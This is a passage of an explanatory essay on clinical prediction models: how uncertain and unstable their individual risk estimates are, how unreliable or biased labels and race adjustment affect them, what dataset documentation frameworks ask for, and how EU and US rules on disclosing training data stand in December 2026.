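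They also measure the flip rate, which is how often two networks disagree about whether to treat the same patient. If 30 of 100 trained networks put a patient above the treatment threshold and 70 put her below it, 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 42%. The rate is highest, at about 50%, when the networks split evenly.

A hospital installs one network and keeps it, so the patient would get the same prediction if she came back tomorrow with the same readings. But her readings would vary a little. The five blood pressure readings in the earlier example ran from 95 to 104. Entered one at a time into the invented pneumonia formula, they would put the 80-year-old's risk between 15% and 13%. Training the network again on a small dataset could change her prediction far more than this, but she and her doctor can see only the variation that comes from repeated readings.

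### Telling people how uncertain a risk is

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that every model show how uncertain its predictions are. A few already do, including the CRASH tool for brain injuries, which gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, the doctor would need to rely on something else.

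Accounting for the uncertainty can change the advice. In one example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%, so he would choose a biopsy based on the first figure but not the second.

The case against showing intervals is mainly that they may confuse or frighten patients without changing what they do. A 30% risk of death already means that nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who die. Riley and colleagues therefore don't recommend telling every patient about the interval by default. But a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of such uncertainty, after hearing from a consultant that a patient had a 70% chance of survival and wondering how reliable the figure could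 have been.

*Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026) reports that a child with a predicted risk of 20% got between 10% and 30% from refitted versions of the model. The threshold for high risk was 8%, so all of these versions would class the child as high-risk. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a way to build models whose individual predictions vary less.

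Outside tests usually leave this uncertainty out. Developers publish one equation, and a team at another hospital that tests it reports a confidence interval that covers only chance in its own sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, add the missing part:

total variance of a test result = variance from the model + variance from the test sample

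They estimate the first term by repeating the test with many plausible versions of the model. In their case study, the model's share of the variance was 12% for the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and what happened. The model's share was 78% for the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. The test sample accounts for the other 22% of the slope's variance. Because an interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, the usual interval, which counts only the test sample's part, would be less than half as wide as it should be. A team in that position would learn little about calibration by testing more patients, and more by refitting the model to a larger dataset.

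A hospital that buys a model needs to know how that model performs, whatever other models its developers might have produced. Sadatsafavi and colleagues agree that someone must test the model as it will be used, but they think a buyer should also care how strong the evidence behind it is. That seems right for a hospital that plans to retrain its copy on local patients, because retraining will produce one of those other models.

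### Agreement without a single illness

So far, reliability has meant getting the same answer again. Psychiatry shows why that differs from getting the right one. Suppose a committee defines an illness as sleeping less than six hours on at least ten of the past 14 nights and losing more than three kilograms. Two clinicians using the same sleep diary and scales would agree on nearly every patient, and kappa would be close to 1. But the patients they diagnose might include one with depression, one with an overactive thyroid and one caring for a new baby. A model could predict the diagnosis very well, and a doctor using its prediction would still not know what to treat.

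Starke, De Clercq and colleagues (2020), in *Computing schizophrenia*, describe real diagnostic manuals in similar terms. They say that most current psychiatric diagnoses are purely descriptive and aim mainly for validity and agreement between raters, "not for underlying pathophysiology" (the processes in the body that produce an illness). Validity here can't mean fidelity to those processes, since they say that was not the aim.

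Clinicians often disagree about real diagnoses too. Starke and colleagues cite considerable disagreement among experts about schizophrenia, and Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.28 for agreement among specialist psychiatrists on major depression. Starke and colleagues conclude that psychiatric models rest on a "shaky ground truth".

The two problems call for different remedies. If several leading psychiatrists labelled each patient independently, a model could learn a more consistent version of the diagnosis, and Starke and colleagues think this could help patients whose doctors are unsure. But more consistent labels would not show that schizophrenia is one illness. To investigate that, Starke and colleagues look to methods that group patients without using the diagnosis. One study they cite found subtypes of schizophrenia with different brain anatomy, which also differed in illness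 duration and some symptoms. They also worry that a model trained on the existing categories could lead people to treat a working label as a natural fact.

Clinicians can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. In the United States, doctors have long diagnosed schizophrenia disproportionately often in African Americans and Latin Americans, and Starke and colleagues suggest that stereotypes and missed diagnoses of other illnesses may be among the reasons. If two clinicians share a stereotype and misdiagnose the same ten patients, those ten count as agreements and raise kappa.

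A diagnosis that covers several illnesses may still be useful for prediction, for instance if most people who have it respond to the same drug. But researchers still have to measure the response, and psychiatrists don't agree on what counts as a good outcome of treatment. For this reason, Starke and colleagues are cautious about the study that favoured amisulpride and olanzapine for first episodes of psychosis.

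### Consistent and wrong

The care-management algorithm predicted the cost of care, a label that is reliable but measures the wrong thing. A model refitted on new patients from the same insurer would make much the same predictions.

A narrow range of refitted predictions can mislead in the same way as a narrow margin of error. In the earlier example of undertesting, the model learned a risk of 5% for group B instead of 10%. With 100,000 people from that group, 95% of refitted models would give a risk between about 4.9% and 5.1%. Riley and Collins say that bootstrapping tests stability only in the population that supplied the data. The most stable model would also be one that gives every patient the same risk. Consistent predictions therefore don't answer Mittelstadt and Floridi's objection, which concerns what the recorded values mean.

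Unreliable labels also limit what any test of a model can show. Suppose 30 of 100 patients are truly ill, and the clinician who labels the test data recognises 25 of them and wrongly labels 5 healthy people as ill. A model that classified every patient correctly would get an AUC of only 0.88 on these labels, while one that copied the clinician's labels, including the ten mistakes, would get 1. Nobody could tell from the scores alone that the first model was better, or that its apparent errors were the clinician's mistakes.

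Repeated labelling can correct much of this. If three such clinicians labelled each patient and made their mistakes independently, the perfect model's AUC against the majority label would rise to about 0.97. Real disagreements may not be independent, since some of the Glasgow consultants seem to have used the scale in different ways. A hospital can still find out how large the problem is by asking a second clinician to label the same patients, whereas rechecking the cost records would not reveal that cost was the wrong label.

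## If a model improves care, does the origin of its data matter?

The origin of a model's data matters less once a good trial has shown that using the model helps patients, though it still affects which patients the result applies to and how long it will hold. Most of the problems described so far concern what a prediction means, and a patient who is alive because her doctor acted on a prediction has little reason to care whether the labels the model learned from recorded illness accurately. Several philosophers have developed this argument, which is the best reply to the critique of data as an objective analogue.

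### Schizophrenia and lupus

Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, begin with a common way of handling bias, in which a developer keeps the differences between groups that reflect real differences in illness and removes those that come from prejudice. They argue that in much of medicine nobody can reliably tell the two apart, and they compare two diseases.

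American psychiatrists are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in White patients with similar symptoms. A program trained on their records would probably use race as a predictor and repeat the mistake. But lupus, an autoimmune disease, is more common in people of African, Asian or Hispanic descent, so a program that ignored ethnicity might miss it more often in the people most at risk.

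In the records, both patterns appear as a higher rate of diagnosis in a minority. Doctors define both illnesses by lists of criteria and don't fully understand the causes of either, so they have no definitive test to show which diagnoses were right. Removing race from the predictors doesn't solve the problem, because a program can often infer race from postcodes or income, and for lupus the removal might do harm.

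### True because it is useful?

Starke and colleagues think the problem is the idea of truth behind the term "ground truth". This is the correspondence theory, which holds that a statement is true if it corresponds to a fact, so a label is right if the patient really has the illness. They turn instead to the American philosopher William James, who argued in 1907 that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean exactly the same thing.

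Critics have long complained that James made the world depend on what people want from it. Starke and colleagues therefore use a modern version of his theory by the philosopher Hasok Chang, who calls a statement true in given circumstances "if (belief in) it is needed in a coherent activity". An activity is coherent when its parts work together to achieve its aim, and wanting them to do so isn't enough. For example, a badly set bone will still heal crooked even if the doctors agree that it is straight.

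Medicine aims to make patients better, so Starke and colleagues want to judge models by therapeutic usefulness. A hospital could compare a program that ignores ethnicity with one that uses it. If the second gave better results for both Black and White patients, treating the two groups differently would be useful and, in this sense, true. They expect this outcome for lupus and the opposite for schizophrenia, but they insist on testing because a program that uses ethnicity might correct for the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black patients.

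The practical advice is easier to accept than the theory of truth. Suppose a model gives a 40% risk to patients whose real risk is 20%. Nurses check everyone above 30%, and fewer patients die as a result. The figure helps the nurses, but a doctor who repeats it to a family will be telling them twice the real risk. Chang could say that the figure is true for one activity and not for the other. It is simpler to call the figure false but good enough for deciding whom to check, as Bokulich and Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view would.

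Starke and colleagues also rely on knowledge of the data's social origin, which their approach seems to make unnecessary. They distrust the schizophrenia diagnoses because researchers have compared how psychiatrists diagnose Black and White patients with similar symptoms. With this knowledge, a hospital can tell which two programs are worth comparing.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

A second group of philosophers asks when a doctor is justified in believing a prediction. Reliabilists answer that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. A reliable process in this sense must be usually right, not just consistent. *Grounds for trust* (2019), the first full statement of the view for computer simulations, compares simulations to espresso machines. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next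 one will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, they argue, doctors are justified in trusting its results even though nobody can follow its calculations. They doubt that a second program that explains the first would be enough, because someone would then have to explain the second. Doctors should look for other signs of reliability:

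- The program's answers agree with known solutions and experimental data.
- Its results don't depend on quirks of the model.
- Its methods have a history of success.
- Experts have judged it sound.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another sign, that people and the program do better together than either does alone.

However, Durán (2025), the theory's main author, counts the way people collect and curate data among the signs of reliability, and argues in *Beyond transparency* that accuracy alone is not enough. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, and when they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to about chance. Durán says that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for concluding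 from someone's face that he was a criminal, since who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. On his account, a doctor doesn't need to know where a model's data came from, but somebody competent must have dealt with the question.

Durán adds that a program may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' judgement. De Boer and Kudina (2022), in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, trace a similar problem in Taiwan to the training data, which came from one New York hospital with generally affluent patients. Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, and Watson's advice did not allow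 for this. Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that patients would do worse on Watson's advice, but an oncologist who knows where the training data came from has a reason to check the doses before following it.

Even a reliable prediction doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Two doctors both want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

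### London's case against demanding explanations

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Theories have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much of the breast as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy without benefiting patients.

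*Putting explainable AI in context* sets out the main objections. Models that detect only correlations could be dangerous and damage patients' trust in doctors, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that developers could in principle replace any black box with an interpretable model. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice".

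The history London recounts should make critics of health data cautious too. Their accounts of how skewed data will mislead a model are also theories, and they can be wrong. In Chang and colleagues' simulations, undertesting sometimes left the ranking of patients almost unchanged. But London also asks for "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits", and a good AUC on recorded labels doesn't meet that standard. The care-management algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and it still gave Black patients too little help.

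### A fall in deaths

A sepsis alert for nurses in emergency departments comes closer to London's standard. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, a literature review, describes a study of the alert, which used a deep-learning model, by Boussina and colleagues. After the alert came into use, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received all the recommended treatments rose by 5 points. If the alert caused the whole fall, it saved about one life for every 53 patients with sepsis, and the nurses didn't need to know how the training data had been labelled.

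A fall in the sepsis death rate after an alert is introduced doesn't prove that the alert caused it, since staffing, treatments and patients change too. A change in how staff record sepsis could also produce such a fall. Suppose a hospital recognises 1,000 cases of sepsis a year, and 100 of these patients die. With the alert, staff notice 300 milder cases that they would otherwise have recorded as something else, and 5 of those patients die, as they would have done anyway. The death rate among patients with sepsis falls from 10% to 8.1%, a drop of 1.9 points, even though the alert has saved nobody. Boussina and colleagues' result may well be real, but to judge it a reader has to know how patients came to count as having sepsis before and after the alert was introduced.

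A trial that randomises emergency departments can avoid both problems, as long as the researchers count deaths among all patients who arrive, whatever their diagnosis. If enough departments take part and clearly fewer patients die where staff use the alert, the alert helped those patients on average, even if its developers trained it on badly chosen labels from an unrepresentative hospital. The critique of data as an objective analogue then gives no reason to reject the model for those patients during the trial period.

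Youssef and colleagues note that researchers rarely study models in real use, so few hospitals will have such a result. Without a trial, a hospital has only the model's test scores, which can share the faults of the training data, and whatever it can find out about how people made those data.

### What a trial's average can hide

A model can help patients on average while harming some of them. Here are the results of an invented trial with 10,000 patients, half of whom receive care guided by a model.

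| | Patients in each half | Deaths without the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 4,500 | 450 (10%) | 360 (8%) |
| Minority group | 500 | 50 (10%) | 70 (14%) |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 430 (8.6%) |

The overall benefit is statistically significant, but the 20 extra deaths in the minority group fall just short of the usual threshold, so the researchers might not report them as harm. They could check many groups, but if they check 20, about one will look helped or harmed by chance alone. Knowing where the data came from gives them a reason to choose particular groups before the trial starts. For example, if doctors undertested the minority group in the training data, the researchers should choose that group and enrol more of its members.

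Starke and colleagues foresee this problem. They suggest John Rawls's difference principle, which gives priority to the worst off, so that benefit to the majority can't justify neglect of a vulnerable minority. They also suggest that regulators refuse to approve any program that performs worse in ethnic minorities. The two proposals can conflict. If a model lowers mortality from 10% to 7% in the majority and from 10% to 9% in the minority, the regulators' rule would block it because the minority gains less. Rawls's principle would favour it because the worst off would face a risk of 9% instead of 10%.

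A model's usefulness also has to be measured, and those measurements depend on where and how they were collected. Starke and colleagues list several outcomes for schizophrenia, including symptom scales, hospital admissions, patients' own reports of well-being and how many patients stop taking their drugs. They add that the course of the illness depends heavily on social context, so the right measure may differ between places. If a trial counts hospital admissions, a patient who can't afford to come back will look like a success. Improvement in lupus is easier to measure, because doctors have standard scores and can test for signs such as protein in the urine.

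Finally, a benefit can disappear when the conditions behind it change. As in the earlier lactate example, a model can depend on doctors testing only the patients they worry about. If a trial showed that such a model saves lives and the hospital then started testing everyone, the trial's result would no longer apply. Only someone who knew why some patients in the training data had lactate results and others didn't would see that. Apparent success can also be misleading, as with the self-fulfilling predictions that raised the AUC while patients died.

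### Skewed data as evidence about care

Some researchers accept that health data are skewed and ask what they can learn from the skew. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) observes that machine-learning researchers have traditionally assumed that data and labels are "anchored in objective truths", but that a long history of discrimination complicates health data. *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI* (Ouyang, 2023) describes a proposal by Kadija Ferryman, Maxine Mackintosh and Marzyeh Ghassemi to treat biased clinical data as archaeologists treat artefacts, as evidence of the practices and beliefs of the people who made them. Ghassemi also compares the data to a cracked mirror, which still reflects something.

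The care-management algorithm shows why this is useful. Cost underestimated Black patients' need because less was spent on them, but the same figures are good evidence that they received less care than equally ill White patients. *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Woite and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from the MIMIC-IV records. Among patients who were about equally ill, doctors put White patients on invasive ventilation significantly more often than Asian, Black or Hispanic patients. A model trained to predict ventilation would learn this difference, but a hospital that treated it as an artefact would investigate it.

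Ferryman takes the idea further in Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data*. She says that if a model is less accurate for women or for people with public insurance, this indicates that care is not equitable. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a model may also do worse for a group because it had few examples from that group, the illness looks different in them, or a device such as an oximeter misreads them. Lower accuracy is a good reason to look for unequal care, but it doesn't by itself show that care is unequal.

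The approach also gives modellers more to do. In a post on the University of Oslo's *Health data as political artifacts*, Ferryman suggests adding anthropologists, sociologists and historians to the teams that design health tools. Ghassemi recommends bringing in a bioethicist or a suitably trained clinician while the team is still deciding what to predict. At that stage they could stop the team from using cost as the label for need, whereas a trial would come after the model was built.

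### Experts who disagree about bias

Many people who build or use medical AI would accept this approach, but some do not think there is anything to study. For *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023) interviewed 72 people, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts and 10 developers. Most thought algorithmic bias was a real problem. A small group accepted that it existed but thought the benefits of AI outweighed it. Another small group, which included developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers, denied that it was a problem in medicine or in Australia, where the research team works.

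The deniers came close to treating data as an objective analogue of reality. "An image is just an image that you create from a machine," one developer said. A clinician argued that a rib fracture looks the same whatever the patient's race. This is probably true of the fracture, but patients can differ in whether they get an X-ray, which machine takes it and how it is labelled, and networks have learned from those differences. Mittelstadt and Floridi had inferred this attitude mostly from other people's commentary. These interviews are more direct evidence that some practitioners hold it, but they don't show how common it is, because Aquino and colleagues recruited partly through social media and newsletters and chose other participants for the range of their views.

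Those who thought the benefits outweighed the bias had a better argument. They pointed out that doctors are biased too, and a screening manager added that an algorithm's biases "are able to be measured". Like Starke and colleagues, they compare a model with the care that patients would otherwise receive. Aquino and colleagues reply that this view gives people a reason to do nothing. But it needn't, since people can try to correct a bias they can measure.

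The interviewees also disagreed about whether models should use race. Some wanted to leave it out so that a model couldn't learn prejudice from it. Others wanted to include it, partly to find out which groups were missing out on care. A substantial number were unsure, in part because identities are hard to turn into categories. One regulatory expert had ten backgrounds and asked which to use.

### Family history and race adjustment

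Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested a case where including race in an algorithm might help because a predictor is recorded less well for one group. Family history is a standard predictor of bowel cancer. Among 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a relative with the disease, although Black participants had slightly more bowel cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know their family history.

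The researchers built two models of ten-year bowel cancer risk. Both used age, sex, family history, past screening and lifestyle. The second also used race and let the effect of family history differ between Black and White participants. The table shows the odds of cancer in each model for people who are otherwise alike, relative to a White participant with no known family history.

| | Model without race | Model with race |
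|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The last figure is the product of the effects of race (1.376), family history (1.802) and their interaction (0.564). A reported family history raised the odds by 80% for White participants and hardly at all for Black participants. The model without race averaged these effects and underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

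Adding race barely improved the ranking of patients, with the AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611. Calibration improved for both groups. Adding race had a larger effect on which patients the model rated as high risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the model without race, and 74.4% under the model with it. If clinics offered screening by predicted risk, more Black patients would get it. Zink and colleagues did not test whether this would prevent any deaths.

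The results held when Zink and colleagues adjusted for education, income and insurance, and when they defined family history and cancer in other ways. But poor recording of family history can explain only a small part of the 38% higher odds of cancer among Black participants with no known family history. If 6% of them really had an affected relative, and this raised their odds by 80%, as it did for White participants, the odds for the whole group would rise by only about 5%. The researchers accept that other causes contribute, such as unequal screening, access to care and environment. So the adjustment mostly uses race as a proxy for things that the model doesn't measure at all.

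Critics had objected to race adjustment for years before this study. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned that tools that "correct" for race may direct more attention or resources to White patients than to minorities. An older kidney function equation, for example, assumed that Black people have more muscle, and researchers replaced it in 2021. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) write in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* that the use of race is highly contentious because people fear it perpetuates unequal care. Ouyang reports a 2023 study in which adding attributes such as self-reported race sometimes made risk scores worse for minorities, and quotes Ghassemi's view that no single answer is right for every score. Zink and colleagues agree that adjustment can fail, for instance when the model overfits or the label is biased.

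The adjustment also depends on family history staying badly recorded. If a clinic trained its staff to ask every patient the same careful questions, a Black patient's reported family history might become as informative as a White patient's. The model would still give it almost no weight, and would underestimate the risk of a Black patient whose mother and brother had both had bowel cancer.

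## What should be known about a dataset before its predictions are trusted?

Before trusting a model, a hospital needs to know where the training data came from, why they were first recorded, who is missing from them and how the outcome labels were made. For example, a clinic that takes careful family histories from everyone should find out how the researchers collected family histories before it uses the race-adjusted bowel cancer model.

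Several groups have published guidance on recording such facts. *Healthsheet* (Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general questionnaire about machine-learning datasets for people who compile health data. Its team interviewed 21 experts and tried the questions on three public datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them to build or test medical AI. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting guideline for papers on clinical prediction models.

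| | Healthsheet | STANDING Together | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who collected the data, when, and with which devices | The setting that first produced the data, why the compilers chose it, and what patients were told | The type of source, such as a trial or routine care, with dates and places |
| Original purpose | Why someone created the dataset, who paid, and what nobody should use it for | Why someone created the dataset, and how that differs from the model's intended use | Only the authors' reasons for using the data |
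| Who is missing | Recruitment, languages, and whether disabled people could take part | Missing groups and the reasons, and gaps that differ between groups | Who was eligible, and how representative they are |
| Labels | Who labelled the cases, by what rules, and how often they agreed | Who chose the labels, how they made them, and which are at high risk of bias | How and when the authors assessed the outcome, and why they chose it |

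STANDING Together addresses a dataset's original purpose most directly. Under item 2.3b, developers should report the purposes of their datasets "and how these differ from the intended use of the AI health technology", and explain what any mismatch means for the dataset's suitability. Alderman and colleagues give the example of data from a clinical trial, whose eligibility rules may make the participants unlike the patients the model will be used for.

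A developer could follow this item and still miss the problem. The STANDING Together glossary defines a dataset's purpose as why someone created it and made it available, for instance as a resource for researchers. Researchers compiled the Boston records in MIMIC-IV for other researchers, so a developer who uses them for research could report no mismatch. But doctors ordered the lactate tests in those records to treat patients they were worried about. STANDING Together covers this under data origin, the event or setting that first produced the data. Developers therefore need to compare the intended use with both the purpose and the origin.

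A description of where hospital and clinic data came from should include how the health system is funded and who can use it. These details come close to describing the data's social origin, which PROBAST+AI covers only indirectly. Alderman and colleagues also want compilers to explain why some groups have less data than others. For example, an ethnic group may have fewer scans because its members have trouble getting care, because hospitals near them order fewer scans, or because doctors use a risk calculator that includes ethnicity.

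Healthsheet has the most detailed questions on labels, including what share of cases has a gold-standard label such as a biopsy. The answers can reveal old decisions. For example, neurologists commonly grade disability in multiple sclerosis on the EDSS, which its developer defined for men hospitalized with the disease in the US Army during the Second World War. TRIPOD+AI adds a useful question about whether the authors assessed the outcome the same way across social groups. Authors who trained a model on recorded sepsis would have to answer that doctors decided whom to test, which might lead them to look for undertesting.

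The STANDING Together glossary defines bias as a "systematic deviation from objectivity or neutrality". This suggests that a neutral dataset is possible, which is close to the view that Mittelstadt and Floridi criticise. Elsewhere, Alderman and colleagues write that no dataset is free of limitations and that even error-free measurement would record society's inequalities. That position fits the evidence better, since the care-management algorithm's cost figures were accurate and still reflected inequality.

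### From an answer to a test

These facts help a hospital only if it does something different because of them. The table shows how it might respond to four answers.

| What the documents show | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|
| The developers counted only deaths on the hospital's own wards | Link a year of its own patients to the death register and compare predicted with actual deaths |
| Doctors ordered lactate tests when they were worried, but this hospital tests everyone | Ask for a version that doesn't use test ordering, and check its calibration |
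| Nearly all the training patients had private insurance | Test the predictions separately on local patients without it |
| The label is next year's cost of care | Use the model for budgeting, but not for choosing patients by need |

The documents tell the hospital where to look, but only a comparison with its own patients can show how large the error is.

### Representational veracity

Adebamowo and colleagues want ethics committees, journals and data access committees to review what health data represent, across four domains, before judging how well a model performs. They use the term "representational veracity" for how far stored data still represent the people and conditions they describe when somebody uses them, not only when they were collected. For example, a diagnosis code can stay the same in a database while doctors change what they use it for.

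| Domain | What reviewers check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Material provenance | Whether anyone can reconstruct how the data reached their present form | Nobody recorded which patients the developers excluded |
| Informational descriptors | Whether targets, proxies, labels and categories still capture what people take them to represent | Cost stands in for need |
| Normative authorisation | Whether the permissions and laws under which people entrusted the data cover the new use | An agency uses vaccination records to enforce unrelated laws |
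| Relational community | Whether the people concerned can still contest or influence the use of the data | A project names a community as a source but gives it no say |

A good result in one domain can't make up for a bad result in another. For example, cost is a poor measure of need no matter how well a hospital documents its cost data.

Adebamowo and colleagues propose ten prompts for reviewers, grouped under five headings: targets and proxies, labels and categories, descriptors and transportability, provenance and authorisation, and community and claims. For example, reviewers would check whether a negative label could mean that no test was done rather than that no disease was present. They would also check what role a category such as race plays in the study, since it might stand for biology, for exposure to racism or for a group whose care someone wants to monitor.

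Reviewers would use all ten prompts only for studies that make claims about subgroups, equity, other populations, public health or clinical use. For other studies, they would use only the last prompt and check whether the paper's strongest claim goes beyond what the weakest link in its data can support. This may save less work than it seems to, because a reviewer can hardly find the weakest link without considering the other nine prompts.

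The consequences depend on how serious the problem is:

1. If the data support a narrower claim, the authors restrict the claim.
2. If better documentation would solve the problem, the journal accepts the paper on condition that the authors supply it.
3. If authors propose a clinical use for a population in which the representation is already known to fail, and no narrower claim would help, the journal rejects the paper.

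Adebamowo and colleagues illustrate the third case with polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants. Scores derived from people of European ancestry are, on average, several times more accurate for that group than for people of African ancestry. A journal could publish such a score if the paper presents it as derived from people of European ancestry, but should not accept a paper that recommends it for patients in whom it hasn't been shown to work. An ethics committee could likewise approve a project with limits on use, approve it once the documents arrive, or refuse it.

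Adebamowo and colleagues say their representational-veracity review goes further than construct validity, which they think would have approved the care-management algorithm. A construct-validity review would have approved it only if the construct were use of care. If the construct is need, as in Jacobs and Wallach's analysis, a careful construct-validity review would reject cost as a measure of it, and so would a representational-veracity review.

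Their argument is stronger if the developer decides what construct the model should measure. Suppose a vendor says that its model measures use of care, and a reviewer checks only that. The model could pass without anyone considering whether a hospital should choose patients by expected use. A reviewer can avoid this without a new framework by starting from the intended use. If the vendor must state that hospitals will use the model to find patients who need help, the reviewer can easily see that expected use is the wrong construct.

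The domains of authorisation and community add something to a check of validity. Suppose a health department predicts from vaccination records which families have moved, and another agency uses the predictions to trace people with unpaid fines. The predictions may be accurate and measure what they should, so a validity check would find no fault. But the families gave their details for a vaccination programme. Calling this a failure of veracity is confusing, because the predictions are true and the agency's fault was using them without permission. Adebamowo and colleagues reduce the confusion by rating each domain separately, so a hospital can tell whether a number is wrong or the hospital has no right to use it. They derived the domains by argument, and they don't show that two reviewers using the prompts would reach the same verdict.

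### How much do developers disclose?

Outsiders often can't answer these questions even about well-known datasets. Rostamzadeh and colleagues had to search official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles when they tried to complete their questionnaire for MIMIC-III and two multiple sclerosis datasets. One of the hardest things to find out was how the data were acquired, which they could not establish for some fields even in MIMIC-III, one of the better documented datasets. For one of the multiple sclerosis datasets, they could only assume who had paid for it.

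They also point out that the paper that introduced the original questionnaire had 574 citations by then, but few of the papers citing it had produced a datasheet.

Papers about prediction models often leave out basic facts too. *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records* (Bozkurt et al., 2020) found that most of the studies reviewed gave patients' age and sex, but most omitted race or ethnicity and very few reported socioeconomic status. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found that few of the documents the US Food and Drug Administration publishes about these devices gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and almost none gave socioeconomic information.

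Because of these gaps, a hospital relying on public documents usually can't check whether the data included patients like its own. The gaps don't show that the data were skewed, and manufacturers may have told the regulator more than it published. Both audits looked mainly at who was in the data, which is easier to report than why somebody recorded a value.

### The law in December 2026

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to turning the critique into law. Developers of high-risk AI systems will have to consider where their data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They will also have to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and look for biases and gaps. A developer who treated data as an objective analogue of reality could hardly comply, because that view denies that there are any assumptions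 to state.

An AI system that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as is the case for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Act came into force in August 2024 but gave the makers of such devices until 2 August 2027 to meet these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to as late as 2 August 2028. Under either deadline, Article 10 does not yet bind them. Even when it does, hospitals may learn little from it, because developers will put the detailed account of their data in technical documentation for regulators, and their instructions to users need to describe the training data only where appropriate.

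The European Health Data Space, a separate EU regulation, came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029. Secondary use means using health data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Researchers and companies will apply to national bodies for access, and the permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms. Datasets compiled with public funding will need a quality and utility label. The label covers the data's source, completeness, period and population and, where applicable, how representative the sample is. It has no separate entry for original purpose, so a developer could choose a well-labelled set of billing records without learning how payment had affected the codes.

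The United States is withdrawing its main rule on the subject. Since January 2025, the rule has required developers of certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 "source attributes" (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, the data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performs. The rule covers tools that appear while someone is working in the software (*Decision support interventions*, the official guide, 2024), so the information has been available to the doctor who receives the alert.

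In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued its final HTI-5 rule. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule eliminates these AI "model cards". It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The old requirement therefore still applies in early December. Once it ends, a hospital that wants these facts will have to make them a condition of purchase.

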